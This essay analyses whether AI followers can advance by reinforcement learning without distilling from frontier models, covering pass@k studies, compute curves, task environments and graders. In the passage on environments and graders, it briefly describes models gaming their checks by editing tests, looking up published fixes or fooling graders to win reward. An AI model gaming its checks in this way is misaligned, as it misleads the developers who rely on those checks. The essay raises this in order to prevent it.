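Companies also buy new demonstrations. According to the June 2026 essay that rejected the idea that Chinese developers depend on closed American models, American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same, but on the essay's account, Chinese developers copy models because it is far cheaper and less trouble than managing people. DeepSeek's reservation about human solutions is that they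 often leave out the doubt and checking that a model needs to learn.

### Microsoft's model without a teacher

In June 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model not distilled or adapted from another developer's model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI says that reinforcement learning began from a model with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Microsoft's first prompt was the one DeepSeek had written for R1-Zero.

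The training ran for thousands of steps, and keeping it stable was a central challenge. Small numerical differences between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them built up until the model collapsed. Going back to an earlier copy often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before anyone could see it. Instead, Microsoft collected the model's earlier attempts and used them to train a fresh copy by SFT. About a million attempts were enough to match the old model's performance. Attempts with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as in the OpenThoughts experiments. Microsoft also used this procedure to transfer what one model had learned to a newer base model, so it didn't have to repeat the cold start each time.

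MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model. This places it well above R1-Zero but below the Opus models that GLM-5.2 nearly matched in the same month.

Microsoft used other developers' models as tools. A small Qwen model helped it find near-duplicate documents, and a larger one scored the quality of web pages about code. Language models also rewrote problem statements, rated their difficulty and judged some answers. None of this gave Microsoft's model a stronger model's solutions to imitate, but it would count as help from a teacher under CNAS's broad definition, which includes cleaning data and grading.

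It is harder to tell whether the pre-training text was free of model-written reasoning. Microsoft left out synthetic data, scored web pages with a detector for AI-written text, and excluded sites where it found a lot of it. It also excluded Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. But its web pages run to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek published R1, which let anyone generate reasoning traces. According to the June essay, Microsoft probably didn't catch all of these traces, because they are now all over the internet. A trace that someone pasted into a forum would be easy to miss. For GitHub code, the filters Microsoft describes mostly catch files generated by build tools, so they would not remove a fix that a programmer had copied from a chatbot.

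DeepSeek admits to the same problem. It added no synthetic data when pre-training V3-Base, but it found many answers from OpenAI models in the web pages it had collected and says the model may have learned from them indirectly. For its later experiment, it chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B therefore could not have learned from the reasoning traces of o1 or its successors, but it could have learned from the shorter worked answers that chatbots had been producing since 2022.

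So no one has shown that a modern model can start reasoning after training on purely human text. This matters less for a follower than it might seem, because a follower that lost access to Claude could still collect model-written reasoning from the web as easily as Microsoft could.

### Are first successes the bottleneck?

The June essay argues that getting a first signal is rarely the obstacle in reinforcement learning. In the worst case, the developer can sample many attempts and train on the best, which works but wastes some computing power. The usual difficulties are a lack of varied tasks, graders that make mistakes or that a model can fool, and attempts that are out of date by the time training uses them. A developer has to solve these with its own engineering, and a teacher model's solutions would not help much.

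Microsoft's experience fits this. In describing the training, Microsoft focuses largely on stability, and writes far more about building and checking tasks than about getting the model to pass them for the first time. Lambert likewise describes the first round of SFT as the start of a long process, in which a developer trying to get near GLM-5.2 would still have to generate and filter more data, then polish the model with extensive reinforcement learning. He also notes that Anthropic reported few queries from DeepSeek, and thinks they were probably used to initialize an internal model or run a small experiment.

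However, Microsoft's filter creates a selection effect by removing any problem that the model hardly ever solves, so training never stalls on one. A developer that filters problems this way will seldom find first successes to be the bottleneck, because it works on tasks where they are already common. The drawback is that the model doesn't learn the hard tasks.

### When the cold start comes back

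Getting past the cold start on current tasks doesn't guarantee any success on harder future tasks. Whether it helps depends on what makes those tasks harder.

Some tasks are harder mainly because they are longer. A model that completes each step of a programming job correctly 90 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job in 12 percent of attempts, but a 100-step job only about once in 38,000. If practice on the short jobs raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, it will finish the long ones 37 percent of the time. It will then have got past the next cold start without attempting a long job. The calculation is idealized, since real models can recover from some mistakes and long jobs bring new kinds of error, but it shows why Toulme could expect progress to become easier as a model improves.

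Other tasks are harder because they include a step the model can't do at all. If a physics problem requires a technique the model doesn't know, its success rate will be near zero even if it does every other step perfectly. Lambert's example of a field where a frontier model's solutions would help is research-level physics, as tested by the CritPt benchmark, and those problems are probably of this kind.

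Evidence is mixed on how much reinforcement learning in one field improves performance in others. R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics but scored only 43.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 42.0 percent for the ordinary chat model. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they took so long to check. Microsoft, by contrast, found that including mathematics and science problems in training improved its model's performance on multi-step programming and tool use. Training on those longer tasks did not change its mathematics and science scores. Both results provide little evidence about fields where the model starts with no successes, and researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add an ability that the base model lacks entirely.

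The leading developers work on each new class of task first, so they have no stronger model to copy. They must get their first successes from repeated sampling, easier tasks, hints or hired experts, so none of those tasks strictly requires a teacher. A follower without access to frontier outputs could use the same methods, but it would have to run the failed attempts itself, with fewer chips. Distillation can spare it those attempts only after a leader has released a model that can do the task. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came too late to have been a useful teacher for GLM-5.2 or for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, though it could help with later ones.

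## Whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its starting point

Toulme's argument depends on reinforcement learning giving a model new abilities as well as making its existing ones more reliable, because a follower needs both to catch a leader without a teacher. Suppose a follower's model can repair a certain kind of fault one time in twenty, and training raises that to nineteen times in twenty. Customers get a much better product, but the model still can't repair any kind of fault that it couldn't repair before.

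Researchers have argued since April 2025 about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its starting point. The newest experiments, from November 2026, suggest that it does on tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. They also suggest that it can combine skills the model already has in new ways, provided the model occasionally produces such a combination by chance. The evidence is less encouraging for mathematics problems that a model answers in a single attempt.

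### Counting the problems a model can solve

A model's average score goes up whether it gains new abilities or only becomes more reliable. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary average score. When $k$ is in the hundreds, pass@k is closer to the share of tasks the model can solve at all.

To estimate it, researchers collect $n$ attempts at each task, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. Then

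$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. If two of ten attempts are correct, five drawn at random will all be failures 56 times in 252, or 22 percent of the time, so pass@5 is 78 percent.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Imagine a test of ten problems with these success rates per attempt:

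| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Four easier problems | 50% | 90% |
| Two hard problems | 2% | 20% |
| Two other hard problems | 2% | 0% |
| Two hardest problems | 0% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 21% | 40% |
| Pass@256 | 80% | 60% |

The average score has nearly doubled, but the model no longer solves two problems that it used to solve occasionally. This can happen because training moves probability towards the approaches that earn rewards most often, and away from unusual ones that work on a few other problems.

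### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

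On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

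| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Distillation had the opposite effect to reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored clearly above its own base model, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher, while current RLVR stays within what the base model could already do. If they are right, a follower that stopped distilling from other models could not pass the limits of its base model until it trained a better one.

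The table suggests a narrower explanation for at least part of the loss. Each training step used 128 problems, so over 450 steps the model trained on each of the 2,000 problems about 29 times. In the last 300 steps, its score rose by 16.4 points on those problems but by only 3.2 points on unseen ones. The model was probably overfitting to a small, repetitive training set. A developer can avoid such overfitting by using more tasks.

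The distillation result also comes from only one student model, and Yue and colleagues didn't match distillation and reinforcement learning for data or computing power. The teacher had developed its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, so the student's new ways of reasoning came partly from the method that supposedly can't create them. Yue and colleagues might reply that the larger base model already contained them, but they tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

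Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model can already produce, that limit is a long way off. The trained model solved 28 percent of unseen problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69 percent within 256 attempts. The gap stayed above 40 points with all six training algorithms tested. A follower could therefore more than double its model's single-attempt score on such problems before reaching the limit.

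*What Broke & Why* (2026), a replication, adds little evidence. It reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64. The experiment cost about three dollars and used 30 problems, so solving one more or one fewer changes the pass@64 score by over three points.

### What a large number of attempts can hide

Lucky guesses don't explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The curves also cross in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing.

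A success in one of 256 attempts is useful only if someone or something can pick it out from the 255 failures. Software tests can do that for a small repair, but no one will read 256 versions of a research report. For most users, a model that succeeds that rarely can't do the task. It is also hard to tell whether a model succeeds rarely or never. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256.

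Whether a gain counts as sharpening or new ability also depends on the length of the task. In the 100-step programming job described earlier, raising a model's reliability from 90 to 99 percent per step raises its pass@256 on the whole job from 0.7 percent to nearly 100 percent. Training only sharpened steps the model could already do well, but the model can now finish a job that it almost never finished before, even in 256 attempts.

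### Tasks with many turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit they had found might not apply to agents, which work over many turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to write programs with test results after each try, call software tools, query databases, and find a path across a grid. The trained models did better than the base models at any number of attempts up to 128 per task. This also held with two other training algorithms, with models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic test of command-line work.

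The advantage from training disappeared when the models had few turns. With ten turns per programming task and eight attempts, ordinary training raised the share of tasks the smaller model solved from 48.3 to 59.0 percent. With a quarter of the turns, it lowered the share from 34.0 to 29.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues largely fixed this by varying the turn limit during training.

To find out where the gain came from, they put both versions of the smaller model in identical situations and compared their next steps. In programming, the trained version's step was better in only 46.8 percent of cases. When an error had been deliberately introduced, it was better in 67.3 percent. From those error states, the trained model finished 38.5 percent of tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the base model.

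Training had therefore made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but no less likely to make them. In the idealized 100-step job, practice instead made every step more reliable. Better recovery also makes long jobs possible, because a single error no longer ruins them. The base model assigned about the same probability to the trained model's individual actions as to its own, yet complete successful runs were far less likely under the base model than under the trained one.

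An earlier agent study, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question. The test had 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, and 100 in which the two searches are independent. In each set, the trained model solved five questions that the starting model had not, and failed one that the starting model had solved. Either result alone could be luck, but a split at least as uneven as the combined ten gains and two losses would happen by chance about one time in 25. On mathematics without the tool, the model gained three problems and lost three.

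Zhai and colleagues also trained the same base model by SFT on worked solutions to the same 200 training questions. On the dependent searches, SFT reduced the number of questions the model could solve from 77 to 73, while reinforcement learning raised it to 81. So imitation doesn't always widen a model's abilities as it did for R1's student. The team used few worked solutions, assembled from human annotations, whereas DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples from a strong reasoning model.

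### Joining known skills

Long tasks often require a model to combine skills that it has used only separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, then tested them on problems requiring two to four operations in a row. None solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Other copies of the models also saw 100 worked examples of combined operations. All of them then went through the same reinforcement learning:

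| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2% | 18.0 → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 → 31.1% | 7.3 → 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 → 97.9% | 63.3 → 99.1% |

Gemma, a Google model, improved without any combined examples. Its training logs show that before reinforcement learning, it could solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem. Perhaps as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts were enough to start the improvement.

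These results fit Toulme's account of how a model gets started, since a hundred examples got the two Qwen models started. They also show that a model can master every part of a task and still face a cold start when it has to combine them. A program can write the examples for a toy problem, but for a hard real task, the cheapest source may be a stronger model's outputs.

Qu's explanation also helps reconcile experiments that seemed to conflict. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine two functions it already knew, and that the model then handled longer combinations than it had practised. Training the model to predict the same data token by token had no such effect. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five mathematics problems worked only if the earlier SFT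 data had included some two-problem chains. And *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. The results probably differ because only some of the models ever produced a complete combination during training and were rewarded for it.

Developers can address this by having the model practise on combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes how to make such tasks from existing problems by using the answer to one problem in the next. After practice on chains of two problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 percent on chains of three, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined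 tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising those skills only separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

Models can also generalize in ways that a single score such as pass@k doesn't show. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles that had more numbers than the training puzzles, and puzzles whose solutions were structured differently. They learned solutions that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided ones.

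### New procedures and longer training

Reinforcement learning can also produce procedures that nobody demonstrated. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings, so that they could check every step. They then gave it problems whose ordinary solution was longer than the 256 tokens it could write. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the model solved none in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several rules into one valid step.

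In a comparison with GRPO, SFT on the model's own successful attempts, a simple way for a follower to train without a teacher, improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. SFT trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that didn't make the answer wrong. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are common in the failures. A follower can therefore use its own successes to get through the cold start, but probably needs reinforcement learning to keep improving.

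In a similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B learned to find solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024. In the string experiment, though, the model already knew all the rules and lacked only the space to apply them one at a time. It gained a more efficient procedure rather than a missing fact or technique.

The merged steps didn't overtake the ordinary ones until about 12,500 training iterations, while the main run by Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) discusses the criticism that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find anything new. ProRL, Nvidia's 2025 paper on prolonged training, argued that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model misses even when sampled many times.

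Nvidia's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The team trained the model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks. Its average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Scores stalled or fell several times, and the team got them rising again by resetting training around a recent copy of the model.

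These pass@1 gains can't show whether the model acquired new abilities, but the run closely follows Toulme's sequence of distillation, then long practice. Nvidia still used stronger models to choose reliable science problems for the practice set, keeping those where GPT-4o judged R1's answer consistent with the reference solution.

A later model in the same line stopped improving after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) reports that 535 more steps, with 16 attempts per problem at each step, took 134 hours and left the model's mathematics score at about 62 percent. With 512 attempts per problem instead, the model passed that result on every measure within 98 hours, so it had not reached the limit of what it could learn.

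### The same base model with and without a teacher

Even if reinforcement learning adds ability, distillation from a teacher model may add it with less compute. When DeepSeek tried each method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, distillation from R1 beat reinforcement learning alone by about 26 points on AIME 2024, though DeepSeek's training recipe may explain part of the gap. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, distillation took only two or three passes through the saved samples, while reinforcement learning had to generate its own attempts throughout training. Both results are pass@1 scores, so they don't show how close the reinforcement-learning model was to any upper limit.

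DeepSeek concluded that a small model improves more by learning from a strong one than through large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes far more computing power and may produce a worse result. But DeepSeek also thought that going beyond the existing frontier may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation saves a follower computing power as long as someone else has already built a better model. Once the follower catches up, it has no better model to copy and has to improve the way the leaders do.

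### What the leaders' own progress proves

The leading developers have had no outside teacher all along, and their models have kept improving. Models can therefore improve without one, regardless of what pass@k results show about small models.

This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning alone is enough, because leaders also train better base models and pay experts for demonstrations. If the base model sets the limit, as Yue and colleagues argue, a leader can raise that limit through pre-training, so a leader's progress isn't evidence against their claim. A follower would then have to pre-train a better base model too, and pre-training a larger model takes many advanced chips.

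Interconnects points out that leaders also keep some models internal and use them as teachers to generate training data. A follower can do this too, but its best internal model is usually weaker, so it produces fewer solutions to hard tasks for other models to learn from.

On the other hand, a follower can avoid some of the leader's mistakes without training on the leader's outputs. It can read published methods such as GRPO, and it can see from the leader's products which tasks are achievable and worth practising. The follower then pays for fewer failed research projects, but its model still has to make its own attempts at every task. The leaders' progress shows that this is possible with their budgets, but not whether a developer with a tenth of the computing power can do it fast enough to keep up.

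### Whether the later climb is easier

Toulme expected the climb from Opus 4.8 level to Mythos level to be easier than reaching Opus 4.8 level from scratch. A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose one adjustable number $\theta$ determines the success rate $p$ on a task, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. In GRPO, the average push on $\theta$ is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and each small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives the speed of improvement:

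$$\text{speed} \propto [\,p(1-p)\,]^{3/2}$$

Improvement is fastest when half the attempts succeed. It is about five times slower at a success rate of 10 percent, 127 times slower at 1 percent, and 4,000 times slower at 0.1 percent. It slows in the same way as the success rate approaches 100 percent. A model that succeeds fairly often at a wide range of hard tasks should therefore improve quickly on all of them, as Toulme says. But once it succeeds at nearly every attempt, the developer will need harder tasks, and the model will improve slowly at first on some of these because it will rarely succeed at them.

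In experiments that keep the same tasks, gains slow as training continues. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the first 150 steps added 14.9 points to pass@1 on unseen problems, and the next 300 added 3.2. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, to get past problems that give no training signal.

The calculation leaves out how practice on one task affects performance on another, and Toulme's case depends on that effect. The results from Yuan and colleagues and *Composition-RL* support Toulme's case, because practice on short combinations raised success on longer ones before the model had tried them. A model that has learned to recover from errors should benefit in the same way when its tasks get longer.

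Qu also tested three models that had learned only one of the two operations. Reinforcement learning left their scores at zero, even when Qu added 100 worked examples of combined operations. With 300 examples, they reached between 17 and 40 percent. If Mythos differs from Opus 4.8 mostly in doing longer jobs with familiar skills, a follower near Opus 4.8 level has a good chance of catching up through practice. If Mythos also has knowledge or techniques that the follower's base model lacks, the follower will need to get them from better pre-training, human experts or another model. These pass@k comparisons can't show how much of the difference is of each kind, because the largest model in any of them had 32 billion parameters.

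Later reinforcement learning still takes a lot of compute even with a higher success rate, because attempts get longer. If each attempt grows from 6,000 tokens to 600,000 and the success rate stays the same, each success takes at least a hundred times as much compute to generate.

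## What reinforcement learning consumes: compute, tasks and graders

A follower that copies a teacher model's answers relies on computing that the teacher's owner has already paid for. If it switches to reinforcement learning, the follower has to run every attempt on its own chips, find tasks worth attempting and score the results.

The standard setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 48 problems per training step, with 16 attempts at each and up to 14,336 tokens per attempt. One step can therefore generate up to 11 million tokens. About 400 such steps would generate as much text as DeepSeek's whole dataset for distilling R1, and long runs last thousands of steps.

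DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. According to Khatri and colleagues, that was 3.75 percent of the compute used to pre-train the base model. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A tenfold increase over R1-Zero on the same base model would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5 percent of pre-training compute.

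### How results grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to find out what a developer gets for this compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. Its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

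$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after spending compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that gets the model halfway to the ceiling, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the curve closely predicted the second half.

The curve shows what a shortage of compute costs. With $B$ at 2, about the value the team found for its best method, a leader and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would achieve these shares of the possible gain:

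| Leader's compute | Leader's share of the gain | Follower's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% | 1% |
| 3 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 90% | 8% |
| 10 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99% | 50% |
| 30 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 99.9% | 90% |

With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower does almost as well on tasks where the leader has little left to gain, but it has made little progress on tasks where the leader is still improving. Each curve describes one model and one set of tasks, and a leader near the top of its curve will move on to harder tasks or a better base model. This could help explain how a follower can appear to match the leader on established benchmarks and still be far behind on new ones.

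*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simpler curve, in which the pass rate rises by about the same amount each time compute doubles. The paper argues that the flattening near the ceiling comes so late that most developers short of compute never reach it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then trail by a fixed number of points, even as both used more. This curve and the earlier one both fit the paper's data almost perfectly. Their forecasts held up well in mathematics at twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested forecasts at two to three times the fitted compute. So neither paper shows that the curves hold across a tenfold difference in compute.

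Good engineering also matters, because training methods differ in their ceilings as well as their speed. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduces the kind of numerical mismatch that made Microsoft's model collapse. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, who did the work largely at Meta, this raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. MiniMax, a Chinese follower, had found and published this fix, and the team also used MiniMax's method of updating the weights.

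### A tenth of the compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers combined. That comparison covers all compute, including experiments and serving customers, so the gap in reinforcement learning alone could be larger or smaller. Anthropic's compute spending has since reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is quadrupling every year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

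A follower could make up for some of this by finding better methods than the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that this happens often, because testing a new method takes compute and the leaders can pay more for researchers. Copying the leaders' published or leaked methods is easier. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy followers too, as Meta did when it used MiniMax's work. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Distillation is the only shortcut that Epoch AI thinks clearly helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that even distillation makes up for a tenfold gap.

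Compute seems less important in light of evidence Anthropic has since published. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than outsiders had generally assumed. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. One reply points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

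This seems to help followers, since they can freely copy an algorithm once it is public. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's leading model in about fifteen months, if it had access to all the improvements.

But leaders do not have to publish their improvements. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a follower may lack efficient algorithms as well as chips. Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers: one design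 saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a very large run four times as efficient.

Finding algorithms takes compute too, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. A follower with equal labour and a tenth of the compute would make progress at $0.1^{0.45}$, or 35 percent, of the leader's pace. To match the leader, it would need six to seven times as much labour. The exponents are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out everything a follower learns from others. But it shows how better algorithms could account for most of the progress over time even if which developers make that progress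 depends on their access to compute.

Better data can also count as algorithmic progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment covered only pre-training, at a tiny fraction of the scale of a leading model. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a dataset is a collection of tasks, and tasks are harder to get than web pages.

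### Tasks wear out

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks as the model learns to pass them. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed a problem once the model had passed it in at least 90 percent of its attempts. This increased how much the model could eventually learn, but it left fewer problems to train on as the model improved. A developer therefore has to keep finding harder tasks to keep improving its model.

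A mathematics task needs only a question and an answer, but a task for an agent needs an environment, a setting in which the agent can act and see the results. To build one for software repair, an engineer might take an old version of a program with a known fault, install everything needed to run it, and write tests that fail before the repair and pass afterwards. The engineer also has to prevent the model from looking up the published repair or editing the tests. A model that finds such a shortcut will be rewarded without learning to repair anything, and training will make it use the shortcut more often.

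The environments also have to vary. When Yue and colleagues trained a model on the same 2,000 competition problems about 29 times, it improved much more on those problems than on new ones. Khatri and colleagues found a related effect in runs with fewer attempts per training step, where scores kept rising on problems similar to the training set but soon stopped rising on outside benchmarks. Larger batches avoided this plateau.

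Some useful tasks come from customers. Thompson (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that a company running a popular model collects data it can use to improve the next one. A developer whose coding agent handles millions of real jobs can see where the agent fails and what people want from it. This favours leaders, because they have more customers for difficult work.

### Expert data in America and China

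American developers also buy environments from companies such as Mechanize and worked solutions from expert-data firms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that leaders are in effect distilling too, but from paid human experts. In both cases, a model learns to imitate solutions it could not have produced, and the developer can then apply reinforcement learning. This helps leaders with the cold start too, but they pay more per solution than a follower that copies Claude.

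China has no equivalent industry, according to Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected. Xu visited most of the country's leading developers in 2026. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and considered the effort a waste because the quality was so poor and unreliable. Xu concludes that developers distill from closed models mainly to make up for a shortage of data.

Xu expects the shortage to be worst at independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Such data may help less with reinforcement learning than Xu suggests, because shopping records and videos don't come with hard tasks and reliable checks. Alibaba's cloud and coding products are probably more useful, since their customers bring technical problems.

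CNAS also describes China's suppliers of expert data and environments as underdeveloped, and takes this as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on distillation. Xu argues instead that if copying stopped, demand would create a Chinese data industry much as it did in America, because data work has low margins and few barriers to entry. Some developers would suffer a temporary setback, and the independent ones would suffer most.

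Xu is probably right that this is easier to fix than a shortage of advanced chips, because China has plenty of engineers, mathematicians and scientists to hire. But a new industry also has to learn to write tasks that a model can't cheat on, and a follower would fall behind in the meantime. Neither Xu nor CNAS estimates how long this would take or what it would cost.

### Why graders matter most on hard tasks

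Every attempt also needs a score. A program can compare a number with the correct answer almost for free, but grading a research report or the redesign of a large program requires judgement. Even a small error rate can do great damage when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a grader accepts every good attempt, and also accepts 1 percent of the bad ones by mistake:

| Model's true success rate | Share of accepted attempts that are really good |
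|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

If a model truly succeeds on only 0.1 percent of attempts, training with an imperfect grader would mostly reinforce mistakes. The same grader works well on tasks the model already does half the time. A follower trying to learn the leader's hardest skills therefore needs its best graders early, when its own models are least able to do the tasks.

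Many developers use a language model as the grader. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that such graders can score the intermediate steps of an attempt as well as its result, but that running them takes compute that could go to more attempts or more training. A developer short of chips might therefore want someone else to run the grader.

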